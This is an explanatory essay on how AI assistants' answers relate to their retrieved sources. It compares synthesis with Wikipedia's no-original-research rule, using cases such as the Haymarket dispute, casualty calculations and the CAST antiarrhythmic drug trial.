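# When AI Assistants Should Refrain from Drawing Conclusions Their Sources Do Not State

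## Stated, implied and added: how an answer can relate to its sources

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini often answer questions using web pages they have searched for or files a user has supplied. An assistant can repeat what these documents contain, combine them into a conclusion that none of them states, or add something it learned in training. Wikipedia forbids its editors to combine or add in this way, and a developer can impose much the same rule on an assistant. Readers can then quickly check a repeated statement against the page it came from. But people often ask questions that no single document answers, and an assistant following the rule may be unable to answer them fully.

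### How an assistant answers from documents

A language model on its own answers from what training stored in its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system first fetches documents, and the model then writes its answer with those documents in its input. *Verifiable Knowledge Expansion through Retrieval-Grounded Formal Concept Analysis* (2026) credits the idea to Lewis and colleagues and gives the reason for it, which is that factual answers should rest on outside evidence that people can inspect and update.

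Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the traditional version, in which the system picks out the passages most similar to the question and the model writes from those. Current products do more. According to Google's documentation for its Gemini models, the model decides whether a search would help, writes and runs one or more queries, works through the results, and composes an answer with citations. Google's sample question is who won the Euro 2024 football championship. The first sentence of the answer, that Spain beat England 2-1, is linked to Al Jazeera, and the second, that this was Spain's record fourth title, is linked to UEFA. Each link includes a start and an end position so that software can show which words it covers.

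A system can also add citations after it has written the report. In the research system Anthropic describes, several copies of the model search in parallel, a lead copy combines their findings, and a separate "CitationAgent" then goes through the report and the documents to find where citations belong. Anthropic presents this step as ensuring that every claim gets its proper source, but the step can only find support that exists, and the linked page may still not fully support the sentence that cites it.

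Errors can also arise earlier. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) separates three decisions: which evidence to look for, which source to trust, and which retrieved passages to use. A mistake in any of them can produce the same wrong answer, so readers cannot tell from the answer alone which decision was at fault.

### Five relations between a statement and its sources

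Suppose a user asks what happened to swimming in a small town last spring, and the assistant retrieves two sources. (A source here means a document, or an identified part of one, that the assistant received or retrieved and can point to.) The first is a council report:

> The Harbour Street pool closed on 3 March for roof repairs and reopened on 20 May.

The other is an article in the local newspaper:

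> Mill Lane, the town's only other public pool, stayed shut throughout April after its boiler failed. Membership of the private Seaview swimming club doubled that month.

The assistant might now write any of these sentences.

| Relation to the sources | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Quotation or paraphrase | Harbour Street shut on 3 March for work on its roof. |
| One source entails it | Harbour Street stayed closed for more than two months. |
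| Only several sources together entail it | In April the town had no public pool open. |
| The sources suggest it but do not entail it | Swimmers joined Seaview because the public pools were shut. |
| Absent from all the sources | Harbour Street first opened in 1936. |

The sentence about two months involves some reasoning, since the council report gives two dates but no duration. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) use a similar case in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A passage gives George Harrison's date of birth and the month his first solo album came out, and an assistant reports that he was 25 at the time. The passage doesn't state his age, but it supports the answer by their test, which is whether a reader could fairly put "according to this passage" in front of it.

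The usual word for this relation is entailment, and its definition matters more than one might expect. In the strict logical sense, a text entails a statement if the text cannot be true while the statement is false. Korman, Mack and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Textual Entailment*, show that this fits ordinary reading badly, in both directions. "There are Algerians in Paris" does not strictly guarantee that there are Algerians in France, because Paris could come to belong to another country; every reader draws the conclusion anyway. Meanwhile a handful of axioms strictly implies every theorem that follows from them, including those whose proofs are major intellectual achievements, and nobody would call such a theorem part of what the axioms convey. (A capable model might manage the proof. A reader checking the answer against the cited page would still be lost.)

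Researchers who build language software have therefore mostly used a looser definition. The Text Analysis Conference's *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011) gives the standard wording, that a text entails a statement if, typically, a human reading the text would infer that the statement is most likely true. It allows the reader to use background knowledge, provided that knowledge is not enough on its own. A local historian who reads the council report will agree that Harbour Street opened in 1936, but the report does not entail this, because the historian would believe it without the report. Korman and colleagues would change the test to what a typical reader would be *justified* in inferring, rather than what the reader would infer. For judging assistants, it is enough to say that a source entails a statement when, if the source is true, the statement must be true or an ordinary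 reader would accept it as true.

The sentence about April needs both documents, because the council report doesn't mention Mill Lane and the newspaper doesn't give Harbour Street's dates. It also depends on the newspaper's phrase "only other", which rules out a third pool. Synthesis is combining material from several sources, or from several parts of one, to reach or imply a conclusion that none of them states. Even a synthesis as simple as addition can rest on unstated premises. Rashkin and colleagues give the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the total for the trilogy as 558. To accept the total, a reader must know that the trilogy consists of exactly these films and must assume that all three figures are for the theatrical editions.

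The Seaview sentence looks much like the April one, but it could be false even if both sources are true, for example if the club had halved its fee. Huang specifically warns that adding a plausible cause to a reported event can create an unsupported claim even when every name in the sentence is correct. Both sentences are inferences, meaning conclusions reached by reasoning from sources, whether or not the reasoning is good.

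The line between suggestion and entailment is disputed. Philosophers of language use H. P. Grice's term "implicature" for what a speaker means without saying it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she replies that she has to work. She means that she is not going but does not say so. Written sources can also contain implicatures. "Most of the passengers survived" would still be true if all of them had, yet Korman and colleagues count "some of the passengers died" as textually entailed because competent readers will infer it. A stricter judge would call it a suggestion, because the writer could add "in fact, all of them did" without self-contradiction.

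Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues (2025), in *Entailed Between the Lines*, accommodate both camps by dividing entailments into explicit and implied ones. In one of their examples, a shopper has forgotten to bring a bag and, cursing himself, tells the cashier that he needs to buy one. The passage explicitly entails that he needs to buy a bag and implies that the shop gives out no free bags. It does not entail, in either sense, that the cashier is middle-aged. They trained a model on each of four older entailment datasets and tested it on new examples of both kinds. All four versions recognized at least 90 per cent of the explicit entailments. On the implied ones, three scored between 50 and 53 per cent, about what guessing would achieve, and the best reached 71. The older datasets had contained few implied entailments. So a verdict of "unsupported" partly reflects the standard the judge, human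 or automatic, has learned to apply.

Neither document contains evidence for or against the 1936 sentence. The date may have been in the model's training data, or the model may have generated a plausible year for a municipal pool, and the sentence would read the same in either case.

### Support and truth

A source supports a statement if we can truthfully put "according to this source" before it. The statement may still be false. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately separate support from truth. They take the source as given and leave its quality to other measures. For example, suppose the newspaper made a mistake and the council really shut Mill Lane to save money. Suppose also that Harbour Street did open in 1936.

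| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported** | Harbour Street closed on 3 March. | Mill Lane's boiler failed. |
| **Unsupported** | Harbour Street first opened in 1936. | Harbour Street first opened in 1952. |

An answer can fall in the top right cell simply because its source is out of date. Huang imagines a passage that names the previous holder of some office, and a user who asks who holds it today. An answer that repeats the name is faithful to the passage but wrong. The current holder's name would be right, but the passage doesn't support it. If the user had asked who held the office according to the document, the old name would have been correct, so whether faithfulness or correctness matters depends partly on how the question is worded.

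Confabulation, in the narrow sense, is content presented as fact that has no basis in the sources or in the world. Only the 1952 sentence qualifies. Other people draw the boundary elsewhere, and published error rates depend on where they draw it. The generative AI volume of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines confabulation as "the production of confidently stated but erroneous or false content". This covers everything in the right-hand column, including the boiler. The volume then extends the term to outputs that diverge from the prompt or other input. Read broadly, this also covers the 1936 sentence, at least if the user had asked for an answer based only on the two documents.

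NIST treats "hallucination" as a colloquial synonym, and notes the complaint that the word ascribes human characteristics to software. Researchers on automatic summarization have used it for everything in the bottom row, whether true or false. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) classifies a summary as hallucinated if any part of it lacks support in the input document. In the survey's example, an article reports that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary stating that the agency rejected the vaccine contradicts the article. A summary adding that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine does not contradict the article, but it is also hallucinated because the addition cannot be checked against the article. By this usage the 1936 sentence is a hallucination and the boiler sentence is not, while under NIST's first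 definition the reverse is true.

The summarization researchers were also the first to measure how much material falls in the bottom left cell. For *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), trained annotators compared one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles with the articles. Each of the four systems tested put unsupported material into more than 70 per cent of its summaries. Even for the best system, over 90 per cent of this material was wrong. The BBC journalists' own summaries contained unsupported material 77 per cent of the time, but Maynez and colleagues presumed those summaries to be true. Journalists can add true material because they know things about a story that the article leaves out.

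A year later Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual!*, found that a much larger share of unsupported content was true. They used BART, a newer model, to summarize 800 BBC articles, and checked 2,838 names, dates and numbers in the summaries individually. Of these, 441 were unsupported but true and 421 were unsupported and false. In a typical true case, the article mentions only "Mr Juncker" and the summary calls him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker. The two studies' results differ partly because they counted differently. Maynez and colleagues judged whole summaries, so one false detail made the entire summary count as false, and they required all three annotators to agree before calling an unsupported summary true. Neither ratio should be applied to present-day assistants, which run on far more capable models. The distinction between unsupported and false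 still applies, however, and a system can produce many unsupported statements that are true.

Cao and colleagues also tried to sort the true additions from the false ones automatically. They compared the probability a model assigned to each name given only the rest of the summary with the probability a model assigned to it given the article too. A reader of the summary doesn't have these probabilities. A simple classifier that used them, along with whether the name appeared in the article, was 91 per cent accurate at telling true from false.

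### What a strict rule removes and a loose rule hides

A grounding rule is an instruction or training target that tells an assistant to state only what its sources support. The strictest form permits only quotation and paraphrase. In the swimming pool example, it removes the invented 1952 date and the guess about Seaview, but also the correct 1936 date and the sentence about April, which is probably the one the user most wanted. The user gets a separate account of each closure and has to notice the overlap without help. The false statement about the boiler stays because it has a source. A milder rule that allows entailed conclusions would keep the April sentence, but someone must then judge what the sources entail, which raises all the difficulties described above.

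Developers who try to enforce either policy face the same conflict between what the model already knows and what its documents say. According to *FaithfulRAG* (2025), existing methods that hold a model to its documents suppress its own knowledge, which often makes it more likely to misinterpret the documents. *When Context Misleads* (2026) considers the opposite approach, simply discounting the retrieved text. This would give more true answers where the text is misleading but do worse when the task is to follow the text strictly.

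A loose rule allows an answer to present supported and unsupported claims in the same way. According to NIST, high-integrity information "distinguishes fact from fiction, opinion, and inference", but a loose rule doesn't require an answer to do this. The swimming answer would state three claims with equal confidence: the April closure, which follows from the sources; the reason people joined Seaview, which is a guess; and the year Harbour Street opened, which has no basis in the sources. The reader couldn't tell which was which without researching the matter again.

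## Wikipedia's rule against combining sources

The best-known grounding rule is Wikipedia's ban on "original research", which is older than today's AI assistants and applies to human editors. They may not add a fact, idea or conclusion that no reliable source has published.

Under Wikipedia's no original research policy, as worded in April 2024, original research includes any analysis or synthesis of published material that reaches or implies a conclusion the sources don't state. A source "directly supports" a statement only if it contains the information explicitly. This test is narrower than entailment, which includes whatever an ordinary reader would infer. A reliable source for the statement must exist somewhere in the world, in any language, but the article doesn't have to cite it unless someone challenges the statement or is likely to. For example, editors don't have to cite a source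 for the fact that Paris is the capital of France, because sources plainly exist and nobody will object.

### From A and B to C

Suppose one reliable source states A and another states B. An editor may report each claim with its own citation, but may not combine them to state or imply a third claim, C, that neither source mentions. The same rule applies to two passages in a single source. The editor may report the argument that A and B lead to C only if a reliable author has already published that argument about the subject of the article.

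The policy's simplest example is a sentence about the United Nations, written two ways. Both versions begin with the UN's stated objective of maintaining international peace and security. One continues "but since its creation there have been 160 wars", which implies that the UN has failed. The other continues "and since its creation there have been only 160 wars", which implies that it has done rather well.

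Each half of either sentence could have an excellent source, perhaps the UN Charter for the objective and a historian's count for the wars. But the link between the halves, made by the words "but" and "only", has no source. Judging whether 160 wars is a lot would require an estimate of how many there would have been without the UN, and neither fact provides one. Readers draw the conclusion themselves, an effect that experimenters have studied with other misleading combinations of true statements. Removing the connecting word may not be enough, since two sentences placed side by side can suggest the same contrast, and the rule covers implied conclusions as well as stated ones.

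A longer example comes from a real article about a dispute between two authors, whom the policy calls Smith and Jones. Smith accused Jones of plagiarism for copying references from another author's book. Jones replied that it is proper for scholars to use other people's books to find references. An editor may report both statements because their sources discuss this dispute.

The unacceptable version adds a paragraph about Harvard's manual *Writing with Sources*, which tells writers to cite the source they actually consulted. Jones may have broken that rule, but the manual doesn't call this plagiarism, which it defines as using a source's information, ideas, words or structure without citing it. Readers will conclude that Jones did not plagiarize, though the paragraph never says so. Even if the paragraph describes the manual accurately, that conclusion depends on the unstated premise that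 Harvard's definition is the right one to judge Jones by. He might be guilty of plagiarism under another university's definition. To keep the paragraph, an editor would need a reliable source that discusses the Smith and Jones dispute and makes the same point about the manual.

In both examples, the conclusion goes beyond the facts. But the rule as worded also covers conclusions that do follow from the facts, so an editor who reads it literally could delete the sentence about the town having no public pool open in April.

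Some Wikipedians have argued against reading the rule so strictly. Wikipedia's page on combining sources, an essay by editors, treats some forms of synthesis as legitimate because articles invariably draw on more than one source. Several sources can jointly support a compound statement even if none contains all of it. According to the essay, this can also improve articles and help editors avoid the appearance of plagiarism, presumably because a sentence built from several sources is less likely to follow the wording of one. The essay still rules out conclusions based on "improper synthesis", so editors have to decide case by case what counts as improper.

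### Calculations, pictures and original documents

The policy doesn't count paraphrasing a source, translating it faithfully or transcribing a recording as original research. Editors may also take information from maps, charts, graphs and tables, provided the reading is straightforward and other editors agree that it reflects the source.

When the source is a picture, "straightforward" can cover very little. In November 2017 an editor asked on Wikipedia's no original research noticeboard, where editors ask one another for rulings, whether an article could use artwork from the *Star Fox* video games to argue that the hero, Fox McCloud, had had his legs amputated. (The discussions are in the page's *Archive 40*.) The editor Masem replied that a picture can establish that McCloud is a fox and that he is orange, but not that he has lost his legs. The game's programmer and its producer had both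 denied the amputation.

Routine calculations are also exempt. Editors may add numbers, convert units or work out someone's age, so they could state that Harbour Street stayed closed for more than two months. Under the policy, editors must agree that the result is correct and that it is "a meaningful reflection of the sources". They should also not compare statistics from sources that used different methods.

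A noticeboard discussion from October 2017 shows where a calculation stops being routine. An editor called Nihlus1 had found a source, Bodart, that gave the percentage of Austro-Hungarian casualties on each front in the First World War. Nihlus1 multiplied these percentages by the totals for the whole war and added the results to articles on the separate fronts. The calculation was well supported for deaths. Bodart gave a total of 1,213,368 deaths on the same page as the percentages, and the total that Wikipedia already cited, from British data, was almost the same. Applying the percentages to Bodart's total gave about 728,000 deaths on the Eastern Front.

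The number of wounded was harder to work out. As far as Nihlus1 recalled, Bodart gave no total for them, so Nihlus1 combined Bodart's percentages with the British total of 3.62 million. The British data had almost no breakdown by front. Nihlus1 admitted that this was "technically an extrapolation" but considered it small because the two sources agreed so closely on deaths. Alcherin, who had raised the question, pointed out that Bodart's percentages were for casualties in general. Applying them to the dead and the wounded separately assumes that the ratio of wounded to dead was the same on every front, which neither source establishes. Alcherin thought this came "dangerously close" to forbidden synthesis, but would accept the figures if they carried a sign for "approximately", a citation for the British total and an explanation of how Nihlus1 had calculated them.

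Editors were less forgiving a month later. Someone had taken a published estimate that 3 per cent of rape allegations were malicious, multiplied it by the 13,774 rapes reported in 2008, and written that this suggested 413 malicious accusations. RegentsPark objected that the two numbers came from different sources, which might have used different methods. The result was also far too precise. A published 3 per cent may be a rounded figure for anything between 2.5 and 3.5, so the answer could be anywhere from about 344 to 482. The deleted passage also described the 3 per cent as a share of the *false* allegations, which were themselves 12 per cent of the total. On that reading the answer is about 50. Checking the multiplication would not have revealed any of these problems, because it was correct.

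The policy is stricter about primary sources, which are original materials close to an event, such as diaries, census results, court records and scientific papers that report a new experiment. Editors may use them only for straightforward descriptions that any educated person could verify without specialized knowledge. Any analysis or interpretation must come from a secondary source, meaning a published work by someone who has studied the primary material. For example, an editor can cite a novel to summarize its plot but must cite a critic to explain what it means.

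### Why Wikipedia adopted the rule

Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, gave his reasons in messages to a mailing list for editors. In *Crackpot articles* (2003), he wrote about some doubtful physics articles. He said that if an idea was well known but scientists rejected it, Wikipedia should have an article that made the rejection clear. If one anonymous crank had made it up, editors should delete the article, "not for being false, but for failing the test of confirmability".

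He went further in two messages from December 2004, which editors copied into Wikipedia's *No original research (draft rewrite 5th December 2004 to 5th February 2005)*. He explained that the term "original research" had begun mainly as a practical way to deal with physics cranks. Wikipedians were not equipped to decide whether a novel theory was valid, but they could check whether a reputable journal had published it and leave the judgement to people better able to make it.

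Three days later Wales applied the same reasoning to synthesis, which he thought came up most often in history. Some editors were writing new historical narratives and citing primary sources for each step. Even if every citation was accurate, Wikipedia was "poorly equipped to judge" whether the whole synthesis was reasonable. He complained that people who understood why editors shouldn't combine experimental results into new physics sometimes didn't see that the same applied to history.

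The draft rewrite's second argument concerns what readers can check. Suppose an editor is writing about one of Stephen Hawking's theories, and Hawking tells the editor over a beer that he now thinks the theory is rubbish. The editor may not add this to the article, although it is true and comes from the best possible authority, because readers don't know who the editor is and have no reason to believe the story. The editor could take it to *The Times* of London instead. Reporters, editors and possibly lawyers would check it, and Hawking and other physicists could respond. Once the newspaper had published it, anyone could add it to Wikipedia.

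The people involved recognized that the rule would also keep out good work. According to the draft, Wikipedia would have to turn away even Nobel-level science that had not been published elsewhere first. Some of Wikipedia's sister projects are more permissive. Wikiversity's *Original research* page, for instance, allows contributors to publish new findings but expects them to seek peer review. The ban therefore reflects what an encyclopedia with anonymous authors can check, and is not evidence that synthesis is generally unreliable.

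### The Haymarket dispute

Timothy Messer-Kruse, a historian at Bowling Green State University in Ohio, became the best-known critic of how Wikipedia applies its sourcing rules. He had spent ten years studying the Haymarket affair of 1886, in which someone threw a bomb during an anarchist rally in Chicago and the authorities put several radicals on trial. According to *The “Undue Weight” of Truth on Wikipedia* (Messer-Kruse, 2012), the Wikipedia article claimed that the prosecution "did not offer evidence connecting any of the defendants with the bombing".

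Messer-Kruse knew this was wrong. The court had called 118 witnesses, many of whom described secret meetings and plans to attack police stations. Chemists had testified that a bomb from one anarchist's home resembled, in its unusual mix of metals, shrapnel from a dead policeman's body. In 2009 he deleted the line and explained why, but another editor restored it within minutes. Messer-Kruse cited the trial testimony, which the Library of Congress had put online, and learned that primary documents were not enough and that he needed published books. He waited two years for his own book on the trial to come out and tried again, but his changes lasted five minutes. An editor told him that if all historians but one wrote that the sky was green in 1888, Wikipedia would have to report that most historians thought it was green and one thought it was blue.

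That last objection comes from a different rule, Wikipedia's neutrality policy, which bars editors from giving a minority view "undue weight". More than a century of books had repeated the account that Messer-Kruse disputed. The objection to the testimony does belong to the rule on original research, but it is weaker than it looks. Anyone who reads the transcript can verify that witnesses gave evidence about the defendants, and the policy seems to allow that kind of plain description. Whether the evidence connected them with the bomb is a matter of interpretation, and for that the policy requires a historian. Messer-Kruse was one, but in 2009 he had not yet published his book on the trial.

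Wikipedians disagreed about the case in the comments beneath *Scholars and spin doctors contend with the emergent wikiorder* (Skomorokh, 2012), a piece in Wikipedia's newsletter, *The Signpost*. Fifelfoo thought the outcome was right, and that if Messer-Kruse wanted a different article, he should first change the consensus among scholars. Nbauman remarked that Messer-Kruse had made only about a dozen edits in each of the two years, had cited a blog, and had given up too easily. Uncle G had trouble matching Messer-Kruse's account with the Wikipedia article's recorded history.

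Carrite took his side and gave an example. Messer-Kruse had tried to remove the words "mostly from friendly fire" from the article's statement that eight police officers had died. According to Carrite, no published source stated that most of the eight had died this way, so editors had used the sourcing rules to protect an unsourced claim.

The essay led to changes that his edits had not. *Wikipedia experience sparks national debate* (2012), from Bowling Green State University, reports that by the end of February 2012 the line about the lack of evidence was gone and other volunteers had adopted the rest of his suggestions. Nbauman cited the improved article as proof that Wikipedia can absorb the views of experts. It can, but few experts can get an essay into *The Chronicle of Higher Education* when an editor reverts them. Neither side denied that if most published books contain an error, Wikipedia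 will normally repeat it until the books change. Fifelfoo thought this was how the system should work.

### How well sources support Wikipedia's text

A rule that editors must stick to their sources doesn't guarantee that they do. In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) checked 1,485 English articles about notable people. They split the sentences into nearly 150,000 claims, each stating a single fact. For claims in the main body, they looked for evidence in the web pages that the article cited. For claims in the introduction, which by convention often has no citations, they looked for evidence in the body.

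About 27 per cent of the body claims had no support in the cited pages. About 19 per cent of the introductory claims had no support in the body, even though under Wikipedia's guidelines editors should not put significant information in an introduction unless the article covers it later. These unsupported claims commonly included dates and places of birth and death. Most introductory claims could not be traced through the body to a source, because for 82 per cent of them the sentences in the body that might have supported them had no citations.

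Editors did not necessarily invent the quarter of these biographies that failed the check. Walden and colleagues could use only sources that are free to read online, and many of the articles rely heavily on books and paywalled journalism. They also tested each sentence against its own citations, although an editor may cite a source once, at the end of a paragraph, for everything in it. They left out sentences with no citation and suspect that this makes their results too favourable, because they expect those sentences to do worse. A failed citation also does not necessarily break the rule against original research, which requires only that a suitable source exist somewhere.

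The judging was imperfect too. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, made the full set of judgements after the researchers tested it on 160 claims they had also judged themselves. Agreement among the human judges was only 0.54, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Adding the model's verdicts raised the score to 0.65, so the model agreed with the people about as well as they agreed with one another. That is a reasonable basis for a rough figure, but I would not rely on the difference between 27 per cent and, say, 23.

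The study also shows how much of Wikipedia's text already depends on some combining. Walden and colleagues counted a claim as supported if up to three sentences together supported it. When a body claim needed more than one sentence, those sentences were on average about nine sentences apart. Some of this combining only identifies whom "she" refers to. In other cases no single sentence gives much support and the reader has to put them together, which the policy, read literally, forbids even within one source. Such claims are also harder to check, since the search software the researchers tested was good at finding evidence contained in one sentence but much worse when the evidence was spread over two or three.

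An assistant that faithfully repeats a Wikipedia article can therefore still pass on a claim that the article's sources don't support.

### The 2026 decision on text written by language models

English Wikipedia's editors have largely excluded language models from writing articles. Their first guideline on the subject, dated 24 November 2025 and quoted by Willison (2025), prohibited only generating new articles from scratch. Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that many editors regarded it as a placeholder. On 20 March 2026 they replaced it with a much broader one, by a vote that Quartz gives as 40 to 2. An editor told 404 Media, for *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, that in the months before the vote, reports of problems with model-written text had been overwhelming the volunteers who deal with them.

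Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models prohibits using a model to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions. Editors may use a model to translate articles from other language editions, under separate guidance. They may also ask a model to suggest changes to their own writing and adopt some after review, as long as the model adds no content of its own. The guideline first called these changes "refinements", but the wording had narrowed to "basic copyedits" by 27 March, when Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quoted it.

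The stated reason is that model-written text often violates several of Wikipedia's core content policies. The guideline doesn't single out synthesis, but it warns that a model can go beyond an editor's request and change the meaning of a passage so that the cited sources no longer support it. This can happen to a sentence that was originally sourced properly, and the citation will remain.

The other reason is the labour of checking contributions. Wikipedia's essay on large language models describes an informal social contract under which editors take enough care that others needn't clean up after them. A model can produce a page of plausible text with citations in seconds, and a volunteer then has to open every source. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, Wiki Education's review of 2025, describes staff spot-checking citations by newcomers in its programs to make sure the sources were real.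 Systems such as STORM, built to draft whole Wikipedia-style articles, would add to that work however good their average draft.

The vote records what experienced editors concluded after months of cleaning up text from whatever models contributors happened to use, often presumably with little checking. It doesn't measure how often models misstate their sources. The guideline is also hard to enforce. Some people naturally write like a language model, so it requires more than stylistic evidence before anyone imposes sanctions.

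### Which reasons apply to an assistant

Wales argued mainly that Wikipedians couldn't judge new conclusions and should leave this to publishers who could. An assistant's user can judge some new conclusions but not others. Someone with the two documents about the swimming pools can confirm the April closure in a minute. But someone who asks for a new interpretation of the Haymarket trial, based on the testimony of 118 witnesses, is much more like the Wikipedians Wales had in mind. Even if every citation is accurate, the user won't know whether the interpretation is reasonable.

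The Hawking argument applies fully to anything a model adds from its training. A user cannot check where the 1936 opening date came from, just as a Wikipedia reader cannot check what was said in a conversation over a beer. The argument is much weaker against a conclusion drawn from documents that the user can open.

A user can also ask the assistant how it reached its conclusion, while the anonymous editor who wrote a sentence on Wikipedia may have left years ago. This weakens the case for a ban, but only partly, because the model generates its explanation much as it generated the answer, and the explanation can be wrong too. An explanation helps most when it cites the passages and lists the steps, so that the user can check them without trusting the assistant.

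The danger in the United Nations example may be greater with assistants. A user who asks why the UN has failed could receive the sentence with "but", and a user who asks why it has succeeded could receive the one with "only", both with working links. On Wikipedia, editors would see both versions on the same page and argue about them, but users in private conversations don't see each other's answers.

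Assistants also lack the other editors that Wikipedia's exceptions depend on. A calculation is routine only if editors agree that it is correct and meaningful, and it took a second editor to notice what was doubtful about the Austro-Hungarian wounded. An assistant could still meet Alcherin's proposed conditions by marking the figure as approximate, citing a source for each number and explaining the calculation. The user would then at least have the information a second editor needs to check it.

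However, a ban hurts an assistant's user more than a Wikipedia editor. An editor with a new conclusion can publish it elsewhere and come back, as Messer-Kruse did with his book, though that was slow and frustrating. An assistant's user may ask about something nobody will publish an article on, such as whether a small town had a public pool open last April.

Wikipedia's policy exempts talk pages from this rule. Editors use those pages to discuss articles and evaluate sources, and they often reason from A and B to C. The discussion of the casualty figures is mostly reasoning of this kind. An assistant's answer to one person's question is much like such a discussion, because the person can object, ask for the source or supply a missing fact. A long report with citations is closer to an article, especially if the user forwards it to colleagues who haven't seen the conversation.

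## How conclusions drawn across sources go wrong, and when they succeed

When Alcherin questioned the figures for the Austro-Hungarian wounded, the multiplication was correct and nobody seriously doubted either source, but combining the two was a mistake. Sound sources can lead to a false conclusion in several different ways, some of which can mislead even an assistant that only repeats what it has read. Combining sources has also produced medical ideas that no single article contained.

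### Small doubts add up

The claim that the town had no public pool open in April depends on four premises: Harbour Street was shut all month, Mill Lane was shut all month, the town had no third public pool, and both documents describe the same year (neither quoted passage gives one). If each premise is 95 per cent likely to be true, and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is about 81 per cent.

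The philosopher Ernest Adams studied the general form of this question. He defined the uncertainty of a statement as the probability that it is false. In a valid argument, meaning one whose conclusion must be true if all its premises are, the uncertainty of the conclusion C is at most the sum of the uncertainties of the premises:

U(C) ≤ U(P₁) + U(P₂) + … + U(Pₙ)

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013), Suppes first established in 1966 that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the sum of its premises' uncertainties. This is because the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the chance of that is never more than the sum of the chances that each premise is false. If four premises each have 5 per cent uncertainty, the sum is 20 per cent, so the conclusion is at least 80 per cent likely.

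The conclusion's probability falls to exactly 80 per cent only if no two premises can be false at once and any false premise makes the conclusion false. If the premises are independent and the conclusion needs all four, its probability is 0.95 to the fourth power, or about 81 per cent. If the premises are either all true or all false, perhaps because one clerk supplied them all, it is 95 per cent. In the pools example, independent premises would give slightly more than 81 per cent, because a third pool might also have been shut.

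Four premises reduce a conclusion's probability only a little, but longer chains reduce it a lot. A conclusion that needs ten independent premises, each 95 per cent probable, is about 60 per cent probable. With twenty such premises the figure falls to 36 per cent, and Adams's bound no longer guarantees any probability above zero. Adams and Levine, who refined the bound in 1975, connect this with the lottery paradox. In a thousand-ticket lottery with one winner, each ticket is nearly certain to lose, yet the conclusion that follows from all thousand of those beliefs, that no ticket will win, is certainly false. A long research report whose recommendation needs twenty separate findings has a milder version of the same problem, even if a reader checks every finding and judges each one well supported.

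The number of citations doesn't show how uncertain a conclusion is, because only the premises it depends on can make it less certain. In the encyclopedia's example, a conclusion needs *p* and at least one of *q* and *r*, while *s* is irrelevant. The uncertainties of the four premises are 1/11, 2/11, 2/11 and 4/11. Adding them all gives an upper limit of 9/11 on the conclusion's uncertainty, which is nearly useless. Dropping *s* lowers the limit to 5/11. Adams and Levine's refinement also halves the weights of *q* and *r*, because the conclusion still follows without one of them, and this lowers the limit to 3/11.

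An argument from *p* and *q* alone would also have a limit of 3/11, so the backup premise doesn't improve the guarantee, because *q* and *r* might share an error. If *q* and *r* are independent, both are false only 4 times in 121, and the backup helps a great deal. So a second newspaper report that Mill Lane was shut makes the conclusion safer only if the second paper didn't get the story from the first.

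All of this applies only to valid arguments. If the sources could all be true and the conclusion still false, Adams's bound does not apply, however reliable the sources are.

### The drugs that stopped the warning sign

Some people have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack, in which the heart's main pumping chamber contracts too early. These can develop into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping. By the late 1980s, cardiologists knew that survivors with extra beats were more likely to die suddenly, and that drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppressed the beats. It was natural to conclude that the drugs would prevent deaths.

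That conclusion depends on two assumptions that neither fact establishes. The extra beats must be a cause of the deaths, not just a sign of a damaged heart, and the drugs must not do comparable harm. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this conclusion. Its *Preliminary report* (1989) states that nobody yet knew whether treatment reduced the risk.

To enter the trial, patients had to have had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and at least six extra beats an hour, with mild symptoms or none, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010). Enrolment began in June 1987 at 27 centres, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a copy of the trial's registry record. Doctors first tried the drugs openly on each patient to find one that suppressed the extra beats. Of the 2,309 patients who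 started this phase, 1,727 responded, and only they entered the double-blind stage, where neither they nor their doctors knew who was taking a drug and who a placebo.

The investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide in April 1989. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on those drugs had died (7.7 per cent), against 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0 per cent). The relative risk was 2.5 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), or about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests, which the drugs should have prevented, came to 33 on the drugs and 9 on placebo. The final count, in NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991), was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs against 26 among 743 on placebo. A third drug, moricizine, stayed in the trial until August 1991, when the investigators dropped it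 too because of excess deaths.

After CAST, it was still true that extra heartbeats predicted sudden death and that the drugs suppressed them. An answer that cited good sources for both facts and concluded that the drugs save lives would therefore have passed a check of each citation.

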